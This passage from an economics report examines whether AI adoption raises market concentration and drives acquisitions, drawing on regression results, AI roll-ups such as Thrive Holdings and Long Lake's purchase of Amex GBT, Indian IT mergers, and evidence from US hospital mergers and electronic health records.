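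The controls are the industry's sales, employment and wages at the start of the period. The sector effects limit the comparison to industries in the same broad sector. The AI job share is measured in standard deviations, so β is how much more concentration rose in an industry whose AI job share grew by one standard deviation more than another's. Firooz and colleagues ran the same regression for the largest firm's share of sales and for markups. Standard errors are in brackets.

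| Estimated β | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Log HHI | 0.262 (0.042) | 0.006 (0.038) |
| Largest firm's share of sales | 0.081 (0.017) | 0.001 (0.013) |
| Log markup | 0.052 (0.027) | 0.042 (0.015) |

In the first period, log HHI rose by 0.262, or about 30% in HHI itself, enough to take an industry from 2,000 to 2,600. The largest firm's share rose by eight percentage points. In the second period, both effects are indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error for the later HHI estimate runs from a fall of about 7% to a rise of about 9%, well below 30%, so imprecision alone doesn't explain the difference between the periods. Markups rose by about 5% in the first period and 4% in the second, although the first estimate is only weakly significant.

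The hump-shaped model that Firooz and colleagues use to explain the change doesn't fit the dates well. In the model, concentration peaks at about 15% adoption, but adoption as measured by the Census Bureau's original question was only 3.7% in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. Even allowing for the question's narrow wording, the US was probably below the peak for most of 2019 to 2025, so under the model, concentration should still have risen with AI adoption.

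Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026), whose work Firooz and colleagues summarise, suggest that the effect depends on whether a new technology makes computing power cheaper or raw data easier to process. When Amazon began renting out computing power through its cloud service, it mainly benefited large firms that already had plenty of data and the means to use AI, and industries became more concentrated. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, made raw data easier to process, which helped smaller firms with less AI, and concentration fell. This explanation also has a timing problem, because few small firms were using language models before 2023.

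If the number of adopters explains the effect, further adoption should keep reducing concentration over the next few years. If the type of technology explains it, the effect could reverse again, for instance if AI agents turn out to work much better in firms with well-organised internal data.

The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) distinguishes firms that use AI from firms that develop it. Adopting non-generative AI was not associated with a significant increase in market power. For generative AI, the paper has only descriptive evidence on how exposed different firms are, which suggests opportunities for smaller firms but also advantages for those with stronger existing capabilities. Firms' AI patenting, however, was associated with faster growth in markups, especially in information and communications technology, where AI is the product being sold. Sales were also more concentrated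 where AI innovation was more concentrated.

This may explain part of the markup result in the job data, because companies that sell AI advertise for AI specialists too. Pricing software may also contribute. Adams and colleagues (2026), also cited by Firooz and colleagues, found that large firms were more likely to use algorithms to set prices and that markups rose at firms that did so.

Rising markups could also come from a cost gap. Firooz and colleagues calculate the markup from a firm's sales and its cost of goods sold, so it rises if AI lowers production costs and the firm keeps its prices the same. It would also rise if a firm replaced production workers with AI and booked the AI as overhead, even if the change saved no money. The markup figures are therefore compatible with the first claim in the argument but are only weak evidence for it.

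### Weaknesses in the concentration data

Job advertisements are a poor measure of AI use now that firms can buy AI tools instead of building them. In 2012, a retailer that wanted to predict demand with machine learning had to hire people to build the system. Today it can buy a subscription, and just over 1% of adopters in the Census survey had hired anyone with AI skills. A noisier measure pushes an estimate towards zero, so the link with concentration might still exist even though it no longer appears in the data. But the same measure is still linked to markups after 2019, which would be odd if it had become mostly noise.

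The concentration figures also cover only listed companies. If an industry has five listed companies with equal sales, its HHI is 2,000. If a private investor then takes one off the stock market, the measured HHI rises to 2,500, although customers have the same choice as before. Most accounting practices and most US hospitals were never listed, so these regressions barely cover the industries where a roll-up is easiest to imagine.

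The industries are also defined nationally. If a chain bought both clinics in a small town, patients there would lose their only alternative, but the national HHI would barely move. National concentration can also rise without local concentration rising, as with the national chains that Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg studied.

None of these comparisons shows that AI caused the changes, as Firooz and colleagues point out. The later period also includes the pandemic, which hurt some industries and helped others regardless of their AI use. The result may not hold outside the US. Lu, Phillips and Yang (2024) found that AI adoption in China was associated with higher concentration.

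The biggest limitation is that the data stop in 2025, before most firms had any experience with AI agents. If agents gave some firms a real cost advantage in 2026, it would not be visible until those firms' annual accounts are published, mostly in 2027, and market shares could take several more years to reflect it.

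## Whether AI is already causing acquisitions

Companies usually announce a takeover as soon as they agree on it, so deal records could show sooner than annual accounts whether AI is leading firms to buy their rivals. Plenty of buyers in 2026 mention AI, but they could mean any of four things:

- The buyer expects to run the target's business more cheaply with AI than the target does.
- The target has data that the buyer's AI could use.
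- The target employs people who know how to build or install AI.
- AI has pushed down prices or revenue in the trade, and two firms merge to cope.

Only the first is the cost-gap mechanism. A company that buys a laboratory for its archive of scans may not run laboratories more cheaply than anyone else, and two firms that merge because customers are paying them less may have the same costs.

The same buyer can have different motives in different deals. In July 2025 Grant Thornton, a US accounting and advisory firm, announced that it would buy Auxis, which uses AI and automation to modernise companies' back offices. According to Bloomberg Law's *Grant Thornton Pads Consulting Line With Outsourcing Firm Auxis* (2025), the deal would add 1,400 employees and a new advisory service. Grant Thornton was buying skills, so the deal is weak evidence of whether it does its own accounting more cheaply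 than its rivals.

### Buying data

The best statistical evidence is about the data that takeover targets hold. *Artificial Intelligence and Merger and Acquisitions*, by Yue Fang, Yingxuan He and Zilong Zhang, covers 3,904 takeovers of US companies by listed firms between 2009 and 2019. It measures a firm's AI capability by counting skills such as deep learning on its employees' LinkedIn profiles. It estimates a target's data holdings less directly, from how often words about data security appear in the risk section of the target's annual report.

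The study first measures investors' reaction by taking the change in the buyer's share price from ten days before the deal was announced to ten days after, and subtracting what the wider market's movement would predict. A buyer whose AI capability was one standard deviation higher had a return 1.76 percentage points higher when the target was rich in data, but AI capability made no significant difference when the target had little data. Fang, He and Zhang's summary for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, puts the overall effect at 52%. That figure looks much larger because it is relative to the usual return, which tends to be small for buyers announcing a deal.

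A rise in the share price doesn't show that the buyer chose the target for its data. To get closer to motive, the study compares each real deal with deals that could have happened but didn't. It pairs the real target with up to five firms that resemble the buyer in industry and size, and the real buyer with up to five firms that resemble the target. A conditional logit model then estimates which characteristics set the real pair apart:

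P(pair i is the real one) = exp(β·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·xⱼ)

Here x describes a pair, β is the weight on each characteristic, and the sum runs over the real pair and its stand-ins. A buyer with high AI capability and a target with a lot of data was the only combination that made a merger significantly more likely. AI-capable buyers had also been hiring more data analysts in the years before their deals, which suggests that they were deliberately looking for data.

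The gains seem to come more from invention than from cost-cutting. After these mergers, patent filings and citations rose compared with those of firms whose merger plans had collapsed for unrelated reasons. Return on assets also rose, which could include some savings. But announcement returns were significantly worse when AI-capable firms bought targets with little data. If AI had let these buyers run any business more cheaply, those deals should have been worth something too. And AI capability raised returns only for buyers with below-median profitability, which is hard to reconcile with low-cost firms taking over high-cost ones.

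These results may not apply to language models, which a company can rent without having its own training data. The data measure also can't cover the small private firms that many AI investors now want to buy, because it comes from annual reports filed with the US securities regulator.

### How an AI roll-up works

The most direct attempts to profit from a cost gap are AI roll-ups. They work roughly like this:

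1. Investors fund a company that builds an AI tool for the routine work of one trade, such as preparing tax returns.
2. The company buys small firms in that trade, mainly for their existing customers.
3. It moves the firms onto the tool, so that each employee can serve more customers.
4. It uses the extra profit to buy more firms, or to borrow money for buying them.

The cost-gap argument starts with an accounting firm that already has lower costs than its rivals, but the company behind a roll-up may never have prepared a tax return before its first purchase. Its investors are betting that it can create a cost gap after buying firms.

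Buying firms with reinvested profit would also be slow. If a small firm earns $1 million a year and a similar firm costs $5 million, the first would need five years of profit to buy the second, or three years and four months if AI raised its profit by half. Roll-ups grow much faster because investors provide most of the money up front.

Investors in roll-ups can make money even if the AI has no effect. If small firms sell for five times their annual profit and large groups sell for eight times, an investor can buy 20 of the firms in the example for $100 million and sell the group for $160 million. The popularity of roll-ups is therefore poor evidence that AI cuts costs.

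The venture capital firm General Catalyst has helped create at least ten AI roll-ups, according to Newcomer's *Inside the VC Roll-up Craze That Has Taken Silicon Valley by Storm*. They include Eudia in legal services, Titan in IT services and Long Lake, which began by managing homeowners' associations. Several investors told Newcomer that Long Lake was gaining traction, but Newcomer had no details and considered it too early to assess roll-ups as a category.

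There is more evidence from Thrive Holdings, which the venture firm Thrive Capital set up with more than $1 billion to spend. OpenAI took a stake in it in December 2025 and placed engineers in its companies. By August 2026 one of those companies, Current, had bought 48 local accounting firms, according to PYMNTS's *Buy the Firm, Then Rebuild It With AI* (2026). Current uses a tax-return agent that Thrive built with OpenAI. An earlier version processed 7,000 returns and cut preparation time by a third in a pilot at Crete, another group of accounting firms that Thrive backs.

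That is a documented saving of labour on one task, although the figure comes from OpenAI, which has a financial interest in the result. If preparing returns made up 30% of a firm's costs, the firm would save 10% overall, before paying for the AI and for people to check its work. People need to check it because Thrive's executives put data-entry accuracy at up to 98%, and even then a return with 100 entries would contain two errors on average. This evidence doesn't establish that the 48 firms have become more profitable, but it does show how acquisitions can standardise an industry's AI, since firms that could each have chosen their own supplier now have an owner that is partly owned by OpenAI.

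Dwelly, a London start-up that buys rental agencies, has raised $263 million since February 2026. It told reporters that one property manager can now look after more than 300 homes, up from about 100 before it introduced AI. If a manager costs £45,000 a year, that would cut the manager's cost per home from £450 to £150. Dwelly's average rent is about £23,000 a year, so the saving would be around 1.3% of rent, before subtracting the cost of the AI.

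Even if AI produces a real saving, that would not explwhy anyone has to buy an agency that could rent a similar tool itself. Roll-ups therefore make most sense where small owners can't or won't install AI themselves. This is probably common today, but it may change before the investment ends.

### Two takeovers worth billions

In a far larger deal, Long Lake agreed on 4 May 2026 to pay about $6.3 billion for American Express Global Business Travel (Amex GBT), the world's largest business travel agency. The price was 60% above the previous closing share price, according to Bloomberg Law's *General Catalyst’s Long Lake to Buy Amex GBT for $6.3 Billion* (2026). TourMaG's *Amex GBT rachetée par Long Lake, spécialisée dans l'IA* reported on 1 October that the sale had closed, with money from Koch Equity Development, lenders and Long Lake's existing investors.

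The premium gives a rough idea of how much Long Lake expects to gain. American Express was due to receive about $1.5 billion for its 30% stake, according to S&P Global (2026), so all the shares cost around $5 billion, of which about $1.9 billion was premium. To earn 10% a year on the premium, Long Lake would need roughly $190 million a year in extra profit. Amex GBT's net profit in 2025 was $111 million, on revenue of $2.7 billion, according to CAPA's *Long Lake to acquire American Express Global Business Travel* (2026). The extra profit would equal 7% of revenue, five times the 1.4% productivity gain that the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected from AI over three years.

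Not all of this has to come from AI. Long Lake may have thought the shares were underpriced, or it may expect faster growth. It has announced plans to put its AI engineers alongside Amex GBT's teams, speed up bookings and resolve travel disruptions, but it has owned the company for only a few weeks, which is too short a time to tell whether these plans will work.

Amex GBT also had reasons to sell that were unrelated to AI. Business Travel News reported rumours from late November 2025 that the company was exploring a sale after failing to lift its share price. It also did not need a new owner to start using AI. PYMNTS's *Amex Lets Claude Book Corporate Travel* (2026) reported that in July 2026, before the takeover closed, the company launched a connection that lets Anthropic's Claude book corporate travel.

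Grant Thornton's $5 billion takeover of CBIZ, another US accounting firm, fits the cost-gap argument even less well. The firms announced the deal on 29 July 2026 and completed it on 2 November, according to Bramwell's (2026) *Grant Thornton Acquisition of CBIZ is a Done Deal*. In its announcement, CBIZ (2026) mentioned Grant Thornton's $1 billion investment in AI and other technology and promised to bring AI-enabled services to more clients, but gave no estimate of savings. Grant Thornton also wasn't clearly the larger firm. CBIZ ranked seventh in the US in 2025 and Grant Thornton eighth, according to CFO Brew's *Grant Thornton to buy CBIZ in $5b deal*.

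A simpler explanation is CBIZ's own finances. Buying a competitor, Marcum, helped raise its revenue by 52% in 2025 but quadrupled its debt and more than tripled its interest costs, according to CPA Trendlines' *Fatal Attraction* (2026). Growth then stalled. By mid-June 2026 the shares had fallen by a third since January, and an activist investor was pressing the company to change course.

That spring, months before CBIZ agreed to sell itself, its chief executive, Jerry Grisko, had nevertheless made an argument close to the cost-gap argument. Asked about AI, he said that CBIZ's scale and investment would help it take business from smaller competitors that couldn't spend as much, according to StockStory's *The 5 Most Interesting Analyst Questions From CBIZ's Q1 Earnings Call*.

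### Mergers under falling prices

AI is a more convincing cause of mergers in India's IT services industry, where the mechanism is lost revenue. These companies have traditionally grown by adding staff to work on clients' software. Suppose a company bills a client $5 million a year for 100 engineers and spends $1 million on management, sales and other overheads. If AI lets 70 engineers do the work and the client insists on paying only for those 70, revenue falls to $3.5 million. Overheads stay at $1 million, so they rise from 20% of revenue to 29%, even though the company has become more productive. Merging with a similar company would let the two share overheads, even if neither had lower costs than the other.

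Business Standard's *AI, revenue pressure may trigger more mergers in mid-tier IT sector* (2026) describes this kind of pressure behind the merger of two mid-sized firms, Happiest Minds and ITC Infotech. Coforge's purchase of Encora and Persistent's purchase of Nagarro follow a similar pattern. Phil Fersht, who runs the research firm HFS, told the newspaper that the market is "increasingly becoming build, buy, or be bought".

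The analysts in the article call AI the catalyst but not the only reason. Clients have been cutting optional projects because of the weak economy, and they want fewer suppliers that can each do more. Happiest Minds' chief executive said the company had lost work because clients also wanted help with SAP, a widely used system for running a business. ITC Infotech is strong in SAP, which would have been a reason to merge before AI. The cost-gap argument still partly applies, because mid-sized firms struggle to pay for the AI engineers, data and software that clients expect.

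US accounting firms were not under the same pressure. The investment bank William Blair estimates that their revenue, excluding acquisitions and weighted by firm size, grew 5.1% in 2025, down from 6.7% in 2024. CBIZ's managers reported little pressure on prices in early 2026, according to StockStory's *CBZ Q1 Deep Dive*. However, *What Grant Thornton's acquisition of CBIZ actually signals* (Britton, 2026) reports that Allan Koltin, a consultant to accounting firms, expects AI to reduce revenue at firms that mainly do routine compliance work.

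### What would count as a wave

Harford identifies merger waves by comparing two years of bids with what chance would produce, and a handful of large deals doesn't meet that test. Attributing a wave to AI would also require a greater rise in deals in trades where AI can do much of the work than in trades where it can't, such as plumbing. At least some buyers should also have had lower costs before their deals.

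The available counts fall far short of this standard. Business Standard names only five notable mergers of Indian IT firms since 2019, too few for a statistical test. In US accounting, private equity firms took part in 34 deals between January and 9 April 2026, or about ten a month, according to Capstone Partners, an investment bank quoted by CFO Brew. Without comparable counts for earlier years, we can't tell whether buying has accelerated.

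Private equity investors began buying into accounting firms around August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't have started the buying. Britton notes that private equity has been doing the same in insurance broking, wealth management and engineering for more than two decades. By 2026 private equity investors held stakes in 10 of the 20 largest US accounting firms. By Koltin's count, about 20 of the 26 largest firms outside the Big Four have taken outside investment, sold themselves or done something similar, such as a deal with an employee ownership plan.

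AI may have sped up acquisitions. About 91% of private equity's purchases in the Capstone figures were add-ons, in which a group that investors already own buys another firm. Capstone reports heavier use of this approach since 2023, when businesses were first trying out ChatGPT. But accounting groups that took outside money in 2021 or 2022 would probably have started buying smaller firms by then anyway. Comparing groups that use AI heavily with groups that don't would be more informative than the timing alone.

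### What earlier merger waves did

If AI sets off a wave of acquisitions, customers may not benefit even where the deals do cut costs. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions in the United States* (Amorim Cabaço, 2025) covers 23,620 deals involving listed US firms from 1977 to 2024. When two firms announced a merger, the shares of the buyer's competitors tended to rise, while those of the target's competitors hardly moved.

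Such a rise has two common explanations. Investors may expect weaker competition to let the remaining firms charge more, or they may take the deal as a sign that other firms in the industry will attract bids. If investors were anticipating more bids, competitors that later became targets should have gained too. But among competitors that were later taken over, the target's had returns of zero and the buyer's had negative returns. Amorim Cabaço concludes that the gains came from weaker competition.

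The study then adds up these unusual share-price movements to track merger activity across the economy. Merger waves preceded falls of up to 0.8% in GDP and consumption and more than 3% in investment, over periods of up to five years. Labour productivity fell and prices rose moderately. The share-price measure strips out general market movements, so a looming recession is less likely to explain both the mergers and the decline, but the measure can't rule out every common cause.

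Amorim Cabaço estimated the overall effect of mergers by comparing a model of the economy with a version in which mergers are illegal. In the model, mergers raise the average markup by 16 percentage points and lower welfare by the equivalent of more than 15% of consumption. Merging firms become more productive, but they use the gain mainly to widen their margins instead of expanding, and their competitors then raise prices too. Banning mergers would increase the number of new firms by 3.7%.

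The 15% figure depends heavily on the model. David (2020), whose work Amorim Cabaço discusses, found that mergers add 14% to output, but assumed perfect competition. Under that assumption mergers can't raise markups, so the efficiency gains dominate. The effect in a given industry presumably depends on how many local competitors remain, and a roll-up that buys one accounting firm in each of 48 towns leaves the number of competitors in each town unchanged.

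Amorim Cabaço's data also cast some doubt on cost gaps as the usual reason for mergers. The typical buyer had a stock market value nearly 90% higher than its target's but was only about 0.2% more productive. Productivity here means revenue relative to inputs, which reflects both efficiency and the ability to charge high prices, so the actual cost advantage could be larger or smaller. Still, even a 5% cost advantage from AI would be unusual by the standards of the past five decades.

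## What hospital mergers show about technology gaps

Takeover records rarely show how advanced each company's technology was beforehand, but researchers can find this out for US hospitals. Lite (2021), in *Essays on the Economics of Health Care, Productivity, and Market Structure*, combined yearly records of the software at more than 5,000 hospitals from 2008 to 2015 with a list of takeovers up to 2014. Lite extended Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg's model from firms that open new sites to firms that buy existing ones, and tested whether hospitals with advanced electronic health records (EHRs) took over hospitals with basic ones.

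Lite scored each hospital's software from 0 to 7, using criteria from HIMSS, a health technology society. A hospital with a score of 1 has computer systems for its laboratory, pharmacy and radiology department. At a score of 4, doctors also order tests and medicines electronically, and software checks the orders. At a score of 7, the hospital has a complete electronic record and can exchange it with other organisations. The average score rose from 2.9 in 2008 to 5.9 in 2015, about 0.43 points a year.

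A hospital counts as advanced in Lite's data if it scores 5 or more, and a hospital system (a group of hospitals with one owner) counts as advanced if its best hospital does. Lite had scores for both sides of 866 takeovers:

| | Less advanced buyer | Advanced buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Less advanced target | 561 | 245 |
| Advanced target | 19 | 41 |

Only the 245 takeovers in the top right, 28% of the total, fit the idea that a technology gap leads to acquisitions. In nearly two-thirds of cases, neither side was advanced.

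The table is hard to reconcile with the average scores, though. By 2014 the average was 5.5, so at least half of all hospitals must have scored 5 or more. Just over half of the takeovers on Lite's list happened in 2013 and 2014, so the table should include far more than 60 advanced targets. Either buyers picked unusually low-scoring hospitals, which Lite's regressions don't support, or the table sorts hospitals by a somewhat different rule.

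### Did low adoption lead to takeovers?

To see whether a low score made a takeover more likely, Lite estimated

takeover in year t = β × score in year t−1 + hospital effect + year effect + error.

The hospital effect removes anything permanent about a hospital, such as its location, and the year effect removes national trends. β therefore shows whether a hospital was more likely to be taken over after a year in which its software was behind by its own standards. The estimate of β is −0.003, so a score one point lower is associated with a chance of takeover 0.3 percentage points higher. The usual chance is 2% to 4% a year. The estimate is not statistically significant, although Lite's introduction calls low adoption a significant predictor of takeover.

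Another version of the regression compares different hospitals in the same state and year, which is closer to the cost-gap argument. Its β is −0.0001, practically zero, so a hospital three points behind its neighbours was no more likely to change hands than they were.

Hospital systems with good software were also the ones that bought hospitals, year after year, but they did not start buying because their software had improved. With each additional point on a hospital's score, the odds that its system would take over another hospital in the following year rose by about 11%. That link disappears when Lite compares each hospital with itself over time. The most obvious explanation is size, since a large chain has more money for both software and acquisitions.

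Lite adjusts for size only through each hospital's staff numbers, which misses most of the problem because a 50-bed hospital may belong to a chain of a hundred hospitals. The definition of an advanced system also favours large chains, since one hospital scoring 5 or more is enough to qualify. If every hospital had an independent 20% chance of scoring that high, a system with one hospital would count as advanced 20% of the time and a system with ten hospitals 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). Some of the 245 takeovers that seem to fit the argument may just be large chains buying small hospitals.

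Technology clearly mattered in some deals. When Wetzel County Hospital in West Virginia planned to join WVU Health, a much larger system, the hospital's chief executive called WVU's health record "the most important piece of the puzzle" because it offered a connection to every doctor in the system. Such a connection can give a small hospital a reason to look for an owner even if the buyer's costs are no lower.

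### How takeovers spread technology

Lite has better evidence for the reverse, that takeovers improve technology. In the year after a takeover, a hospital's score rose by 0.14 points more than it otherwise would have, about a third of a normal year's progress. Over two years, the extra gain was 0.26 points. The one-year estimate was nearly the same, 0.15, when Lite gave more weight to comparison hospitals that resembled the targets. It fell to between 0.06 and 0.08, and was no longer distinguishable from zero, when Lite adjusted for the system a hospital belongs to. That adjustment may remove part of the takeover's effect, because a takeover could improve a hospital's software by bringing it into a better-run system.

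Lite reports that acquired hospitals gained 0.74 points more under technologically advanced buyers than under less advanced ones. Compared with hospitals that had not changed hands, progress slowed by 0.54 points under less advanced buyers, so the net gain under advanced buyers was about 0.20 points. These figures don't average out to 0.14 because this regression uses a smaller sample. The score also records only what a hospital has installed, and doctors may ignore much of it.

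Hospitals that employ their doctors also seem to adopt more technology. About 36% of hospitals employed their doctors in 2008, while most others let independent doctors admit patients. In *The Effect of Hospital–Physician Integration on Health Information Technology Adoption*, Lammers (2012) found almost no difference in adoption between the two groups after adjusting for size, ownership and location. But this comparison could understate the effect of employing doctors. Where running an independent practice is expensive, more doctors take hospital jobs, and software specialists are probably expensive there too, which discourages adoption.

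Lammers got around this by using state laws that forbid some hospitals to employ doctors. Only 15% of the hospitals subject to these laws employed their doctors, compared with 40% of the others. Electronic order entry was in use at 19% and 25% respectively. If the laws affect order entry only by preventing employment, then a 25-point difference in employment caused a 6-point difference in order entry, and employing doctors raises the chance of using it by

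6 ÷ 25 = 0.24, or 24 percentage points.

Lammers's full model, which adjusts for other differences between the hospitals, gives the same 24 points for order entry and 39 points for electronic health records. It shows no significant effect on financial planning software, which a hospital can install without its doctors' cooperation. This supports the explanation that hospitals can more easily get doctors to change how they work when they employ them. But the estimates depend on differences in state law. Hospitals subject to the laws are more often urban and for-profit, and states that have kept such laws may differ from other states in ways nobody measured.

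Doctors' practices had a technology gap, but it didn't lead doctors with less advanced technology to join larger organisations. Everson, Richards and Buntin (2019) followed 291,234 doctors through the "meaningful use" programme, which paid them to use EHRs under the HITECH Act. Of those who stayed independent, 49% met the standard at least once, compared with 70% of those who worked for a hospital or large group throughout. Only about half of the independent doctors who met it between 2011 and 2013 did so again in 2015. Fewer than 20% of doctors who worked for hospitals left the programme, according to Health Data Management's *MU program widened gap between private, group practices*.

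Doctors who joined larger organisations were more likely than other independent doctors to have met the standard before they joined, and the difference grew afterwards. This is the opposite of what we would expect if struggling with the software had pushed doctors to give up their independence. Everson suggested to Medical Xpress (2019) that doctors who are not good with technology may not have the option of joining a larger system. A buyer that wants its new doctors on its own EHR may well prefer doctors who can already use one. The programme could still have made independence less attractive for everyone, including the doctors who coped with it.

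### Electronic records and hospital costs

A technology gap gives a hospital little reason to buy its neighbour if the technology saves no money. *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (Dranove, Forman and colleagues, 2012) examined how hospitals' operating costs changed after they adopted electronic records between 1996 and 2009. On average, costs did not fall, and they often rose, especially with the more advanced systems. Installation cost a typical urban hospital $3 million to $9 million, according to a Congressional Budget Office estimate quoted in the paper, and maintenance cost another $700,000 to $1.35 million a year.

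The effect varied widely around this average, depending on the place. In areas where local industry used a lot of information technology, hospitals' costs were 3.4% lower from the third year after they adopted a basic system. Elsewhere, costs rose by up to 4%. A hospital that spends $200 million a year could therefore save $6.8 million or spend up to $8 million more, depending on its location.

Dranove and colleagues attribute part of this to the local labour market. Hospitals did better where other hospitals employed many IT workers, presumably because they could hire people who had already installed such systems. A concentration of IT workers in other industries didn't help in the same way.

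This cost gap is largely between places, and a buyer can't move a rural hospital to a city with many software specialists, though it could run some of the hospital's IT from headquarters. Experience inside the hospital also mattered. Hospitals with their own software staff avoided much of the initial cost increase from advanced systems, but those without caught up within three years. A buyer whose only advantage was experience would therefore have had little time to profit from it, especially since a takeover can take a year or more to arrange and carry out.

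In the years the study covers, a typical hospital with electronic records did not have the lower costs that are supposed to start a wave of takeovers. The study stops around the time the HITECH Act passed, and today's software is better. It also measures costs, not health, so the records may have been worth having anyway.

### Prices after mergers

If technology gaps weren't behind most hospital mergers, the prospect of higher prices may have been. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, acted against only 13 of more than 1,000 hospital mergers between 2002 and 2020. In *Is There Too Little Antitrust Enforcement in the US Hospital Sector?*, Brot, Cooper and colleagues (2024) applied the FTC's screening tools to these mergers and found that 20% would predictably have weakened competition. The mergers in this group from 2010 to 2015 raised prices by more than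 5%, and US law required the parties to report only about half of them to the FTC.

Hospital mergers raised prices by an average of 1.6% over two years, according to Advisory Board (2024), but the most worrying group, mergers between competing hospitals, raised them by 5.2%. If that group made up a fifth of the mergers behind the average, it caused most of the increase, and the other mergers raised prices by only about 0.7%. The Harris School of Public Policy (2024) reports that the 53 mergers in an average year added $204 million to spending on privately insured patients in the following year. Price increases were larger in poor and rural areas, perhaps because patients there have fewer independent clinics to turn to.

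Insured patients don't see most of this increase on a hospital bill. Employers pay for much of private health insurance in the US. *Who Pays for Rising Health Care Prices?* (Brot, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that employers outside health care responded to higher hospital prices by cutting jobs and reducing payroll by more than the extra cost.

Prices also rise when hospitals buy doctors' practices, which are not their direct competitors. The share of doctors who work for hospitals grew from 27.5% to 47.2% between 2008 and 2016. NBER's *Hospital Acquisitions of Physician Practices Generate Price Increases* (2025) summarises a study of how these purchases affected childbirth prices. Two years after a takeover, doctors' prices were 15.1% higher ($502) and hospitals' were 3.3% higher ($475). Caesarean sections became more common, and the researchers found no improvement in quality.

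Better technology or care might justify higher prices. To check, the researchers looked at doctors who already worked for the hospital when it bought more practices in their specialty. These doctors' own employment had not changed, but their prices rose by about 9%. Stronger bargaining power with insurers explains this better than any improvement in their work. Nearly all the takeovers were too small to require notifying the competition authorities. Hospital employment of doctors spread order entry in Lammers's data, but it can also make care more expensive.

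### One merger from the inside

An average across many mergers can't show whether buyers failed to introduce new technology or introduced it without much benefit. In *The Anatomy of a Hospital System Merger*, Gaynor, Sacarny and colleagues (2021) studied a single takeover to find out. In 2007 a large for-profit chain bought another chain with 49 hospitals. The buyer promised to save tens of millions of dollars, partly by standardising how the hospitals worked.

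None of the 49 hospitals used the buyer's EHR vendor before the takeover. A third did after three years, and nearly 58% after five, when the rollout stopped. Many also dropped vendors that only they had used. The buyer sent in its own executives as well. Of 23 new chief executives whose careers the researchers could trace, 14 had previously worked at one of the buyer's hospitals. By 2015, management practices were about as similar between the two groups of hospitals as within them.

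Even so, neither profits nor patient survival at the acquired hospitals measurably improved over the following seven years. At the buyer's original hospitals, the cost per patient stay rose by 10% relative to other for-profit hospitals, and profit margins fell by 3.3 percentage points. Gaynor and colleagues suspect that managers neglected these hospitals in favour of the new ones.

This merger was a fair test of standardisation but a poor test of a technology gap, because the buyer spread a way of working that wasn't clearly better than the one it replaced. Before the merger, the acquired hospitals had higher profits and better patient survival than the buyer's. The evidence also comes from only one merger, although the price and quality results resemble the averages from larger studies.

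Beaulieu and colleagues compared 246 hospitals acquired between 2009 and 2013 with hospitals that had not merged. Death and readmission rates did not improve, and patients' ratings of their experience got slightly worse, according to Harvard Medical School. Ratings fell mainly where the buyer's own ratings were already poor, and buyers with good ratings did not raise those of the hospitals they acquired. If technology spreads more easily than good care does, an acquired hospital may get the buyer's software without the habits that made it useful elsewhere.

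### Mergers under state supervision

Some US states exempt hospital mergers from federal competition law if they expect the benefits to outweigh the harm. In return, the hospitals accept limits on their prices or profit margins. *Evaluating Substitutes for Federal Antitrust* (Chun, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) compared seven of the ten mergers completed under such agreements with similar mergers without state supervision. The supervised mergers lowered prices by 7.3% relative to hospitals that didn't merge, while the others raised them by 6%.

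However, a limit on prices can reduce quality. Suppose a hospital receives a capped price P for each patient and spends c on basic treatment. Let ε be the percentage by which patient numbers rise when quality rises by 1%. In the model that Chun and colleagues use, the most profitable amount to spend on quality per patient is

ε / (1 + ε) × (P − c).

With P at $10,000, c at $6,000 and ε at 1, the hospital spends $2,000 on quality. After a merger, patients have fewer alternatives, so ε falls. If it falls to 0.5, spending on quality drops to about $1,333. Without a price cap, the merged hospital could charge more, which would make each additional patient more profitable and give it some reason to keep quality up.

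The data fit this fairly well. In highly concentrated markets, supervised mergers had 11.1 percentage points less price growth than unsupervised ones, but deaths within 30 days rose by 0.5 points more, a substantial difference given the average death rate of 13.8%. Across all markets, the difference in overall mortality was not statistically significant, though deaths from heart attacks and heart failure rose significantly more. Seven mergers is also a very small sample. Price limits may not last. Chun and colleagues cite earlier research by Garmon and Bhatt, who found that some hospitals raised prices by as much as 45% relative to comparable hospitals after states repealed their agreements.

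### The case for savings

The American Hospital Association (2019), the hospitals' trade body, published an analysis of 611 hospitals acquired between 2009 and 2017. It found that takeovers lowered operating costs per admission by 2.3%, or about $6.2 million a year at an average acquired hospital. Revenue per admission fell by 3.5%, and death and readmission rates improved. The association's update, *Hospital Merger Benefits*, added 144 takeovers and raised the estimated saving to 3.3%.

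Charles River Associates, the consulting firm that did the analysis, specialises in mergers and competition cases, and the association paid for an earlier report in the series, according to HealthLeaders. The result may still be right, but these connections are a reason to examine the method closely.

The method compares acquired hospitals with others in the same region and year, adjusting for factors such as size, ownership and the types of patient they treat. But the reported variables don't include a fixed effect for each hospital, which Dranove and colleagues used to compare each hospital with its own past. If buyers prefer hospitals that already cost 2% or 3% less to run than their neighbours, the method could show a saving of about that size even if the takeovers changed nothing.

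The analysis also leaves out the buyers' existing hospitals. The association reasons that any savings there would make its estimate too low, but in the takeover that Gaynor and colleagues studied, those were the hospitals whose costs rose. Falling revenue per admission doesn't prove that prices fell, because the measure includes Medicare and Medicaid patients, whose prices the government sets, and can drop when a hospital treats more of them. The association's analysis includes a caution about interpreting this measure. Brot and colleagues used the prices that hospitals negotiate with private insurers, where a merger would strengthen the hospitals' bargaining position.

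Independent research has found much smaller savings. Craig, Grennan and Swanson studied the prices hospitals pay for medical supplies. After a takeover, the acquired hospital paid 3% less for devices that doctors choose, such as stents, while the acquiring hospital paid slightly more. Counting both hospitals and all products, a merger of two hospitals would save about 0.5% on supplies, according to Columbia Business School. This estimate excludes administrative savings, which the association's interviewees thought could be large.

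Those interviews are perhaps the most useful evidence about motives. Leaders of ten hospital systems reported saving 1.5% to 3.5% of total expenses by combining purchasing and back-office work, but said this rarely drives the decision to merge. They gave more weight to data analysis, quality of care and the ability to take on financial risk. These leaders had every reason to present savings as the main motive and did not, so the cost-gap argument probably describes few hospital mergers.

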